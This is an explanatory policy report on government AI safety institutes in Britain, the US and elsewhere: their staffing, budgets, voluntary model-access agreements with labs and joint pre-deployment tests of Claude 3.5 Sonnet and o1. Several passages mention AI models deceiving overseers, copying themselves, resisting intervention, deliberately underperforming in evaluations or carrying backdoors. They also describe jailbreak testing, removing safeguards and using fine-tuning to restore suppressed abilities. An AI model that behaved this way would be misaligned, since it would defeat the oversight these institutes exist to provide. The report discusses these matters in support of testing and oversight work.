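# Government AI safety institutes as public technical capacity outside the frontier labs

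## What are government AI safety institutes, and why were they set up?

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides the UK that now have such a body. Neither of the first two institutes started with regulatory powers. Their staff run tests, do research and give advice, which companies are free to ignore.

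A frontier lab is one of the few companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model is the trained software inside a product like ChatGPT. Developers train it on very large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the result can surprise them. Governments gave this as a reason for concern at their first summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. They wrote in the Bletchley Declaration that the abilities of the most advanced models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), an early survey of the institutes for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, quotes this passage.

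### What the institutes test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. To evaluate a worrying ability, such as breaking into computer systems, testers write tasks that require it, run the model on them and compare its score with those of earlier models or human experts. Safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers evaluate them by asking for help that the model should refuse, then trying new wordings and tricks ("jailbreaks") until the model complies or they run out of ideas.

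According to Araujo and colleagues, the UK institute's early evaluations tested whether AI models could help with cyberattacks, had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, could carry out chains of actions without a human, and could resist jailbreaks.

Misuse is harm that people do with a model, such as a criminal getting its help with an attack. Alignment is whether the model itself reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. The two need different tests. For misuse, an evaluator needs to know how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do, and whether the safeguards would get in the way. To test alignment, the evaluator looks at what the model does when nobody has asked it for harm. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives examples of model conduct that could lead to a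 loss of human control, including deceiving the people in charge, copying itself without permission and adapting to attempts to intervene.

A model may fail a task in an evaluation because the testers did not know how to get the best out of it, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The UK government listed this underestimation of models' abilities as a research problem for the institute. It also said the institute would not declare any particular system "safe".

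Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its developer releases it, has so far depended on voluntary access. Companies grant this access by agreement and can withdraw it, and no law requires them to provide it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and test it without the developer's permission, but these models are rarely the most advanced. The AI Security Institute, as the UK body is now called, found that recent leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that had to rely on downloads would therefore be testing models some months behind those the labs were about to release.

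### From a British taskforce to an international network

The institute model began in Britain. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced plans for an AI Safety Institute. A week later Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, described the change to a House of Lords committee as a move to a more permanent structure, and her *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) enclosed the plan for the new body. The institute launched on 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit.

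Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The department kept the job of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. This division only partly spared the testers from having to promote the technology they were testing, because the founding paper also presents safer AI as a way to increase its adoption in Britain.

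The UK government gave the AI Safety Institute the mission to "minimise surprise" to Britain and the rest of the world from fast and unforeseen progress in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and support voluntary information sharing between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The case for doing this in the public sector was that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that tests touching on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. In addition, most evaluations of the most advanced models were taking place inside the top companies, where governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. By February 2024, the institute had reported that it was testing models before their release.

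The US government announced its institute in the same month as the British one and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Being part of NIST shaped the institute's work. Its strategic vision of May 2024, which Araujo and colleagues quote, sets out plans for testing advanced models before deployment and for safety guidelines and tools. When Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field that October, the US had the most detailed plans, but only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

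Other governments copied the model loosely. Japan established an institute in February 2024 but announced that it would do no research and development, so it seemed likely to use tests that others had designed. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, does some of the same work but also regulates the whole AI market under the EU's AI Act. Araujo and colleagues contrast it with the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the "first wave" and describe as technical government bodies that focus on safety and have no regulatory powers.

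The institutes then began to organise among themselves. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more than twenty countries affirmed their role in international cooperation on AI risk (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The governments behind the Seoul Statement wanted a network that would speed up the science of AI safety and make the institutes' work compatible. They did not define specific goals or mechanisms, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 (*First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Commission. The network gave members a place to compare methods, but no right to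 see a company's model.

Both original institutes have since changed their names. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The US Department of Commerce later renamed its institute and revised its list of tasks, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows science and technology policy; EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates the renaming to June 2025. The American institute got its third name after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency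 officials to move to White House* (2026).

| Country | Name | In use from |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 |
| UK | Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 |
| UK | AI Security Institute (also AISI) | February 2025 |
| US | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 |
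| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 (by 12 October) |

The US centre has stayed inside NIST under all three names. The British institute's own website puts it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page lists it under the Cabinet Office.

### The objection about in-house fixes

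In the Bletchley Declaration, governments attributed the substantial risks of advanced AI to intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. One objection is that this description treats catastrophic risk as a technical fault, which engineers can find by testing, correct with further training or better safeguards, and then test for again. That work requires the model, and much of it also requires the model's parameters, the training data and a great deal of computing power, all of which the frontier labs own. On this view, most of the safety work falls to the companies whose products caused the concern, and some other questions are overlooked, such as whether a company should build a more capable model at all, how fast it should go, and who decides that the model is fit for release.

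A public institute might answer the objection by moving the technical work outside the companies. People with no stake in a product would then look for its faults, and a government would no longer have to rely on a developer's claims about what a model can do. But the companies might still decide whether to build and release a model.

The British founding paper supports both readings. In it, the UK government called for evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" and research on subjects that industry neglected. The government also wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions, and it left developers with a duty to design and run their own safety tests. The government's launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, lists a lab, Google DeepMind, among the institute's partners, alongside the United States and Singapore.

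Ministers replied that governments needed to understand AI better than they did in 2023 before they could regulate it well. Araujo and colleagues add that an institute without powers can still have leverage, because a company that refuses to cooperate with a government body risks stricter rules. The amount of leverage depends on whether the company believes those rules are coming. The same survey reports that some analysts worry the institutes' close relations with industry might affect their impartiality.

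The objection also applies to some of the institutes' work more than the rest. The original British remit included effects on society such as manipulation, biased outputs and damage to democratic institutions. Staff were expected to study some of these after release, using data on how people used the systems. Neither a company nor a government can repair such harms entirely inside a laboratory. The objection stands for the gravest risks, and the British founders conceded it in writing on the release decision. The founding papers cannot establish whether expertise has moved out of the companies.

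### Four things a public body needs

Public technical capacity is a government's ability to test, understand and judge AI systems without relying on the developer's account. It requires people who can design evaluations and recognise misleading results, and access to models that is early and deep enough for the evaluations to be informative. Whether the work has any effect outside the institute also depends on freedom to report, so that neither a company nor a minister can suppress or soften a finding, and on power to act on findings. The strongest form of that power is statutory, meaning authority granted by law, such as a right to demand a model or documents and to punish refusal.

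A body can have any of these without the others. The British institute advertises more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models". It employs the staff directly, but its access depends on the companies' consent. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, no law lets the institute compel a company to share a model, and its early access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026.

An institute can lose its freedom to report findings while keeping its role in testing models. The US centre, under its current name, is still responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading evaluations of their systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. Yet *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says the centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.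 Such a centre may learn a good deal about a model without helping anyone outside government decide whether to trust it.

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, had legal authority from the start, but in 2024 Araujo and colleagues doubted that it had the resources, staff and access to top companies to work at the forefront of evaluation without partnering with the British and the Americans. A regulator with too few staff of its own can demand documents but may struggle to judge them. The British institute was designed without regulatory power. Under its 2023 terms, it could tell the company and the public if it found a dangerous ability in a model, but it could not stop the company from releasing the model.

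The four also do not always grow together. Araujo and colleagues thought that the lack of regulatory powers had helped the first institutes, because they could stay small and specialised and avoid the procedures and political fights that come with authority over an industry. Voluntary access also has a drawback, because an institute that publishes a result embarrassing to a company must then ask that company for access to its next model.

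## How much expertise have governments hired?

Britain has built a large technical team, while the United States has built a small one. The British science department, DSIT (2026), confirmed AISI's figure of more than 100 technical staff in the department's accounts for 2025 to 2026. In a 2026 advert for a new director, AISI put its total at about 200 people, including policy, operations and national security staff, and called its technical team the largest of its kind in any government. Most of AISI's growth is recent. CAIF, a nonprofit that has since hired one of AISI's strategists, says the institute went "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years.

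### Budgets and computing power

DSIT has set aside £240 million for the institute in its research budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The institute gives out some of its money as research grants, so it spends less than that on its own staff and tests.

The US centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That amount is a maximum, since the spending agreement provides "up to $10,000,000", as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. ABC News put it at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which is consistent with the £60 million average at recent exchange rates. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think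 tank, calculates that the loan brings the centre's working budget for 2026 to about $15 million.

IFP also estimated how many technical staff such a budget would pay for. It added overheads to a salary at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, $195,200, for a total of about $350,000 a year per employee. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 42, if the money were spent on nothing else. Staff on loan from other agencies could add a few more. Even so, the American centre can afford fewer than half as many technical people as the British institute already employs.

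American politicians of both parties want to spend more, but they have not settled on a figure. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for the centre. A House bill to write the centre into law would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

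IFP priced two versions of the centre. For $26 million a year, it could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, with little time left for industry or other countries. For $84 million, it could do everything the Trump administration asked of it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP adds that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its government budget that Britain devotes to its institute. That figure is a poor guide to need because it mostly reflects the size of the federal budget, and testing a model costs no more in a large country than in a small one.

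The British institute gets part of its computing power from national machines shared with researchers across the country, and in 2023 ministers promised it priority access. DSIT launched one of these machines, the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in July 2025 and has committed £1 billion to expand the country's computing capacity for AI research twentyfold. For the US centre, IFP estimates computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or roughly $6 million a year in the $84 million version of its cost model.

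### Institutes in other countries

Most of the governments that followed Britain and America gave the job to a body that already existed, or spread it across several.

| Country | Start | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Office inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government agency |
| Singapore | May 2024 | The existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University |
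| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory |
| Canada | November 2024 | New institute, with C$50 million over five years |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Network of universities and other partners under the government's IndiaAI Mission |
| France | Announced January 2025 | Coordinates existing state bodies, with no legal entity of its own |

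Canada's funding averages C$10 million a year, somewhat less than Congress gives the US centre. Headcounts would be hard to compare across these bodies because in France and India the people who do the testing mostly belong to partner organisations and would be doing related work anyway. Such institutes can still be useful, particularly for local languages and local uses of AI, but among both the founding countries and those that followed, only Britain has given a single new body a technical staff of more than 100.

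### A lab's spending for comparison

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. The British institute's annual budget of about $80 million would have covered about four days of that spending, and the US centre's $10 million would have covered about half a day. The labs have grown a great deal since 2024, so the gap is wider today.

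Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's bill went on research and development, including training new models. Training a model occupies many thousands of chips, often for months, while a tester only has to run the finished product. Even demanding evaluations need a tiny fraction of the computing that went into the model, so it doesn't follow that the institutes are 90 or 700 times too small.

The most expensive part of testing is skilled people's time. A model's score depends more and more on the software and tools it is given, so testers have to experiment to find the setup that produces its best performance. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, stumbled on the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A government can fund this work on a modest budget if it can hire the people. The labs'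 billions matter because the labs want to hire the same people, and because some safety research involves training models as well as testing them.

### Pay and the special recruitment route

AISI has advertised total pay of £85,000 to £135,000 for a cyber security researcher, depending on level. Only about half of this is ordinary civil service salary. At the highest advertised level, the base salary is £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" adds £56,230 to £66,230. Without the allowance, the government would be offering AI researchers the pay of a mid-career official. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has brought top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector.

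The other obstacle was the slow pace of civil service hiring. The people the institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law normally requires the civil service to fill posts by fair and open competition, which takes much longer. It also lets the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help, and the science department argued that the team had to start work quickly and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government.

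The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", in which it agrees in advance to a type of post and a selection method, and the institute can then fill several such posts without asking permission for each person. In return, the institute puts candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, reports regularly on whom it has hired, and accepts that the Commission will publish the institute's most senior appointments. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the number of exceptions the department could use, and later offered the same route to other organisations. The institute also seeks out candidates through a specialist team, which few government offices do.

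The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people hired this way at the institute, whose appointments the Commission learned of between April and October 2025. They include the head of testing, the head of alignment, the chief information security officer and several research and software engineers. All 15 have temporary 24-month appointments. The earliest expire in spring 2027, when the institute will have to replace those staff or find another way to keep them.

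American officials face the same difficulty with pay. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. His answer was an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", which suggests stays of a few years. The US centre's hiring rules are a further handicap. According to NIST, it hires only American citizens and expects most of them to work in person, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. The British institute recruits more widely. Its then director described a team "drawn from around the world" in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025).

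### Turnover at the top

The US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, narrowly escaped major staff cuts in early 2025, but in May it was still bracing for changes, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In February, Fortune (2025) had concluded that the centre was "effectively done for", after reports that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

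In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, as director. He started on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post account summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports instead that the department settled on somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

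The job went instead to Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official during Trump's first term, as MeriTalk noted. He stayed about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and said that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting head. ABC News reported in November that Raman was still doing both jobs and that the centre had lost other staff.

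It is less clear how much this damaged the technical work. Two people familiar with the centre told the newsletter Transformer that its testing and research were carrying on as before. The same article, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, reports a widespread view that the centre, though small, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Good researchers can keep testing models for some time without a permanent director, but it is harder for them to win a bigger budget or persuade a sought-after candidate to turn down a lab, and the centre badly needs to do both.

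Britain has also changed directors, with less drama. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in autumn 2025, replacing Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In August 2026, UKTN (2026) reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete would take over. De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute.

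### Movement between labs and institutes

Several of the best-known technical people in both institutes developed their expertise at a lab. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became the British institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*) and began dividing her week between the two jobs. At the US centre, Paul Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning its language models, though he left the company in 2021 and ran a nonprofit research group before joining the government. Burns would have been a third example.

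People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Beaumont instead returned to an intelligence agency, and Brigit Goebelbecker, the strategist CAIF hired, went to a nonprofit.

In Britain the lab veterans work alongside career officials. Nate Burnikell, now chief strategy officer, rose through the civil service. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he worked on the Covid-19 response and the scheme for housing Ukrainian refugees, and later led the institute's research and evaluation teams. According to the 2026 advert for a director, the director and the chief research officer run the institute as equals. The chief research officer is responsible for the science, and the director for policy, national security and operations. Candidates for director did not need to know much about AI,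 provided they could show that they would learn quickly.

Governments have good reason to hire from the labs. In 2023, most of the people who knew how to evaluate the most advanced models worked for the companies that built them. A government that refused to employ them would have had to learn from published papers, which teach the practical knowledge needed for testing only slowly. That knowledge also goes out of date, since someone who left a lab in 2023 has not seen how it works in 2026. A steady flow of new hires from the labs keeps an institute current in a way that permanent staff might not.

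The worry is that people trained at a lab may keep the habit of treating safety as finding and fixing faults, and leave the decision to build a model to somebody else. A tester on a two-year appointment who hopes to work at a lab afterwards also has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, and both the British contracts and Kratsios's tours of duty make that kind of career normal.

The known moves between institutes and labs, a few of them by very senior people, do not show how serious this problem is, because a list of job changes cannot show whether a finding was softer than it should have been. The removal of Burns adds little evidence, since the White House objected to one company with which it was quarrelling and did not claim that lab experience makes testers too lenient. A rule against joining a lab for a year or two after leaving an institute would weaken the incentive to go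 easy on a future employer. It would also make the job less attractive to the people governments have struggled to hire, unless ministers paid them for the wait.

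## What access do companies give, and on what terms?

How much an institute can learn about an unreleased model depends on the access its developer gives. In May 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test models before release, and in June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), nobody had yet settled what the phrase meant in practice. The government asked for the models' weights, meaning their trained parameters. The labs refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have made it harder to refuse others. Britain dropped the request, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

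If the tests ran on the labs' own computers, the labs' employees could watch them. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The labs and the institute agreed that the labs would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. An outside tester cannot easily confirm that a company is keeping such a promise.

### From the public product to the weights

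At the shallowest level of access, a tester uses the product that anyone can buy. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, defends this kind of testing because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A tester who gets usable instructions for a weapon has found a real fault, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could produce them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that usage limits can stop testers from running enough trials for reliable statistics. Because the public already has the model, a warning also comes too late to affect the release.

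With access to an unreleased model, an institute can run the same tests early enough for the developer to fix a fault or postpone the launch. But the developer may keep changing the model afterwards, so the findings may not hold for the released version. A refusal is also as hard to interpret as before.

Developers can give testers a version with reduced or removed safeguards, so that the safeguards don't hide what the model can do. They may switch off the filters, or provide a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse. If such a model still cannot do a dangerous task, it probably lacks the ability, unless the testers designed the task badly. If it succeeds, the testers know roughly what an attacker would gain by defeating the safeguards. They also need the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

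Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester who can read these steps is more likely to be able to tell whether a model that fails a task lacks the ability, is refusing, or is deliberately performing poorly. The steps may also contain dangerous reasoning that the final answer leaves out. But they are an imperfect guide to what happens inside the network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites research in which language models' explanations of their own decisions tended not to match their actual reasoning. Testers should therefore take alarming reasoning seriously, but not treat innocent reasoning as proof of good behaviour.

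Charnock and colleagues count all of this as "black-box" access, because the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, which makes scores less noisy. "White-box" access gives the tester full access to the system, including the option of retraining it.

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. Developers train models to suppress harmful abilities, but researchers have restored them by fine-tuning on a small number of examples. A tester who is allowed to fine-tune a model can estimate what a thief, or a customer with permission to fine-tune it, could do with it. The company can keep the weights on its own servers during these tests, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. If fine-tuning reveals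 nothing dangerous, the tester may have chosen the wrong examples.

A tester who has a model's weights can run any experiment without asking the company, and can study the network's internal signals as it works. This is the best available way to get evidence that a model lacks some harmful tendency, although nobody can yet explain everything that happens inside a large model. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors also need "outside-the-box" information that the weights don't provide, such as the training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

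### The argument over query-only audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in January 2024, all known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access, with at most limited documentation. They argued that a rigorous audit needs more. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can prove that there is none unless the tester makes further assumptions about the system.

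Testers who can only query a system also cannot study its parts separately. When a chatbot declines a request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. A developer who knew the test questions could also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

Deeper access makes attacks easier to find and can provide evidence that a fault is absent. A tester who can see the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output, can calculate an attack instead of searching for one by trial and error. Researchers calculated several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open model, then found that they also worked on these closed models. To show how internal access can help rule out a fault, Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. With queries alone,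 the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. With internal access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to that difference.

The usual objection to deeper access is that it puts trade secrets and security at risk. Charnock and colleagues take these risks seriously. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and an evaluator who works with several labs could pass one lab's know-how to another. Guarding against these risks also takes lab staff time.

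Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can have white-box access without the weights leaving the lab. A lab could run the auditors' experiments on its own servers and return only the results, or invite auditors into a secure room on site, much as nuclear sites admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could be adapted from financial auditing. They say a lab's own employees may be a greater danger to its secrets than auditors are, since labs regularly recruit from one another. They concede that the remote option needs more research, because some intermediate results would let a tester reconstruct the weights. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still thought the tools for giving deep access without exposing sensitive data needed to become more efficient before companies could rely on them at scale.

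*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. That depends on what the auditor is looking for. For misuse, queries to a model without safeguards can reveal much of what an auditor needs to know, because most attackers will also use prompts. TIME reports that the tests Britain wanted to run in 2023 were possible through a chat interface. For alignment, Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is stronger. The auditor needs to know how a model will behave in situations nobody has thought to test, and good behaviour in the tests is limited evidence of that. Even so, the tools for examining a model's internals are immature, and an institute with the weights would still get only partial answers.

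### What the agreements promise

Seven sets of agreements made between 2024 and 2026 describe at least part of what the American and British institutes can expect from the labs.

| Date | Parties | What the testers get | What is public | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | Major new models before and after release | Official summary | No |
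| February 2025 | UK government with Anthropic | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Full text | No |
| July 2025 | UK government with OpenAI | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | Full text | No |
| December 2025 | UK government with Google DeepMind | "Priority technical access" to frontier models | Full text | No |
| December 2025 | UK institute with Google DeepMind | Models, data and ideas for joint research | Company summary | Not stated |
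| By May 2026 | US centre with Anthropic and OpenAI | Updated version of the 2024 terms | Official mention only | Not stated |
| May 2026 | US centre with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Models before and after release, and joint research | Official summary | Not stated |

The American agreements deal directly with testing, but most of their details are not public. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the 2024 memoranda as a framework for receiving models and for research on evaluating and reducing risks. The US institute also planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not say how long before release it would receive a model, in what form, or what would happen if a company declined. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described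 the memoranda as not legally binding.

The Trump administration kept these arrangements but changed their terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said the agency had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the work with Anthropic and OpenAI was continuing under "updated MOUs". An outsider cannot tell whether the testers gained or lost by the change without comparing the old and new texts.

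NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part. The new agreements also supported testing in classified environments, which matters because a government will not want to put secret information about weapons on a company's ordinary servers. NIST did not explain who would control the machines in those environments or whether testers could examine a model's internals there.

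The three British government memoranda are public in full and, by their own terms, voluntary and not legally binding. They contain little about testing. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company agrees to give AISI priority access to its frontier models. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI instead mention the companies' existing partnerships with the institute, without setting out the terms. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to evaluate models before deployment. The memoranda are "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, so separate contracts may exist, for instance on confidentiality.

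Google DeepMind's research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute goes beyond testing. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company, say it will share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and publish joint reports with it. One subject of the research is how to monitor a model's chain of thought. Government researchers may learn more about a model by working alongside its makers than from a few days of testing, but they work on subjects the company has agreed to.

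The government memoranda mostly concern the use of AI. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides planned to improve how citizens reach government information and services online. The science department later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for job seekers. Anthropic describes the project as building on the memorandum. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI across government and the company's possible part in building British computing infrastructure. Google DeepMind agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and to seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum.

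The department that signed these memoranda was asking the same companies for models to test, products to use and help with economic growth. That gives it a reason to avoid a quarrel over access. It could also gain some influence, since a company that hopes to sell to the state has a reason to cooperate with its testers. The DeepMind memorandum includes a promise to avoid conflicts of interest, but only in future procurement. It does not address whether a government that relies on a company's products can judge them freely.

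### The joint tests of late 2024

Two joint exercises by the American and British institutes show how voluntary access worked. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the institutes described their methods in unusual detail.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* both mention a "limited period" for testing before release, but neither gives the number of days. The institutes shared their findings with each company before the launch, and published them four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

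The testers asked the models questions, set them tasks to carry out with software tools, and had experts watch the models work. They also tried to break Sonnet's safeguards. All of this is possible with black-box access. For the tasks, the testers' software sent the model a description of the goal and the available tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated environment and returned the result for the model's next step. Before the full run, staff practised on separate tasks to correct faults in their own prompts and tools.

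They compared each model with several that were already public:

| Test | Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges for a "technical non-expert" | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking challenges for a "cybersecurity apprentice" | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: average improvement to machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
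| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking scores, a challenge counts as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. Some of the gaps between models are only one challenge. On the American challenges, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. At apprentice level, where the British institute had only 14 challenges, Sonnet beat its predecessor by one. o1 made the clearest advance, solving three cryptography challenges in the American set that no other model had completed. The web summary gives o1's apprentice-level score as 36%, while the technical report gives the 46% shown here.

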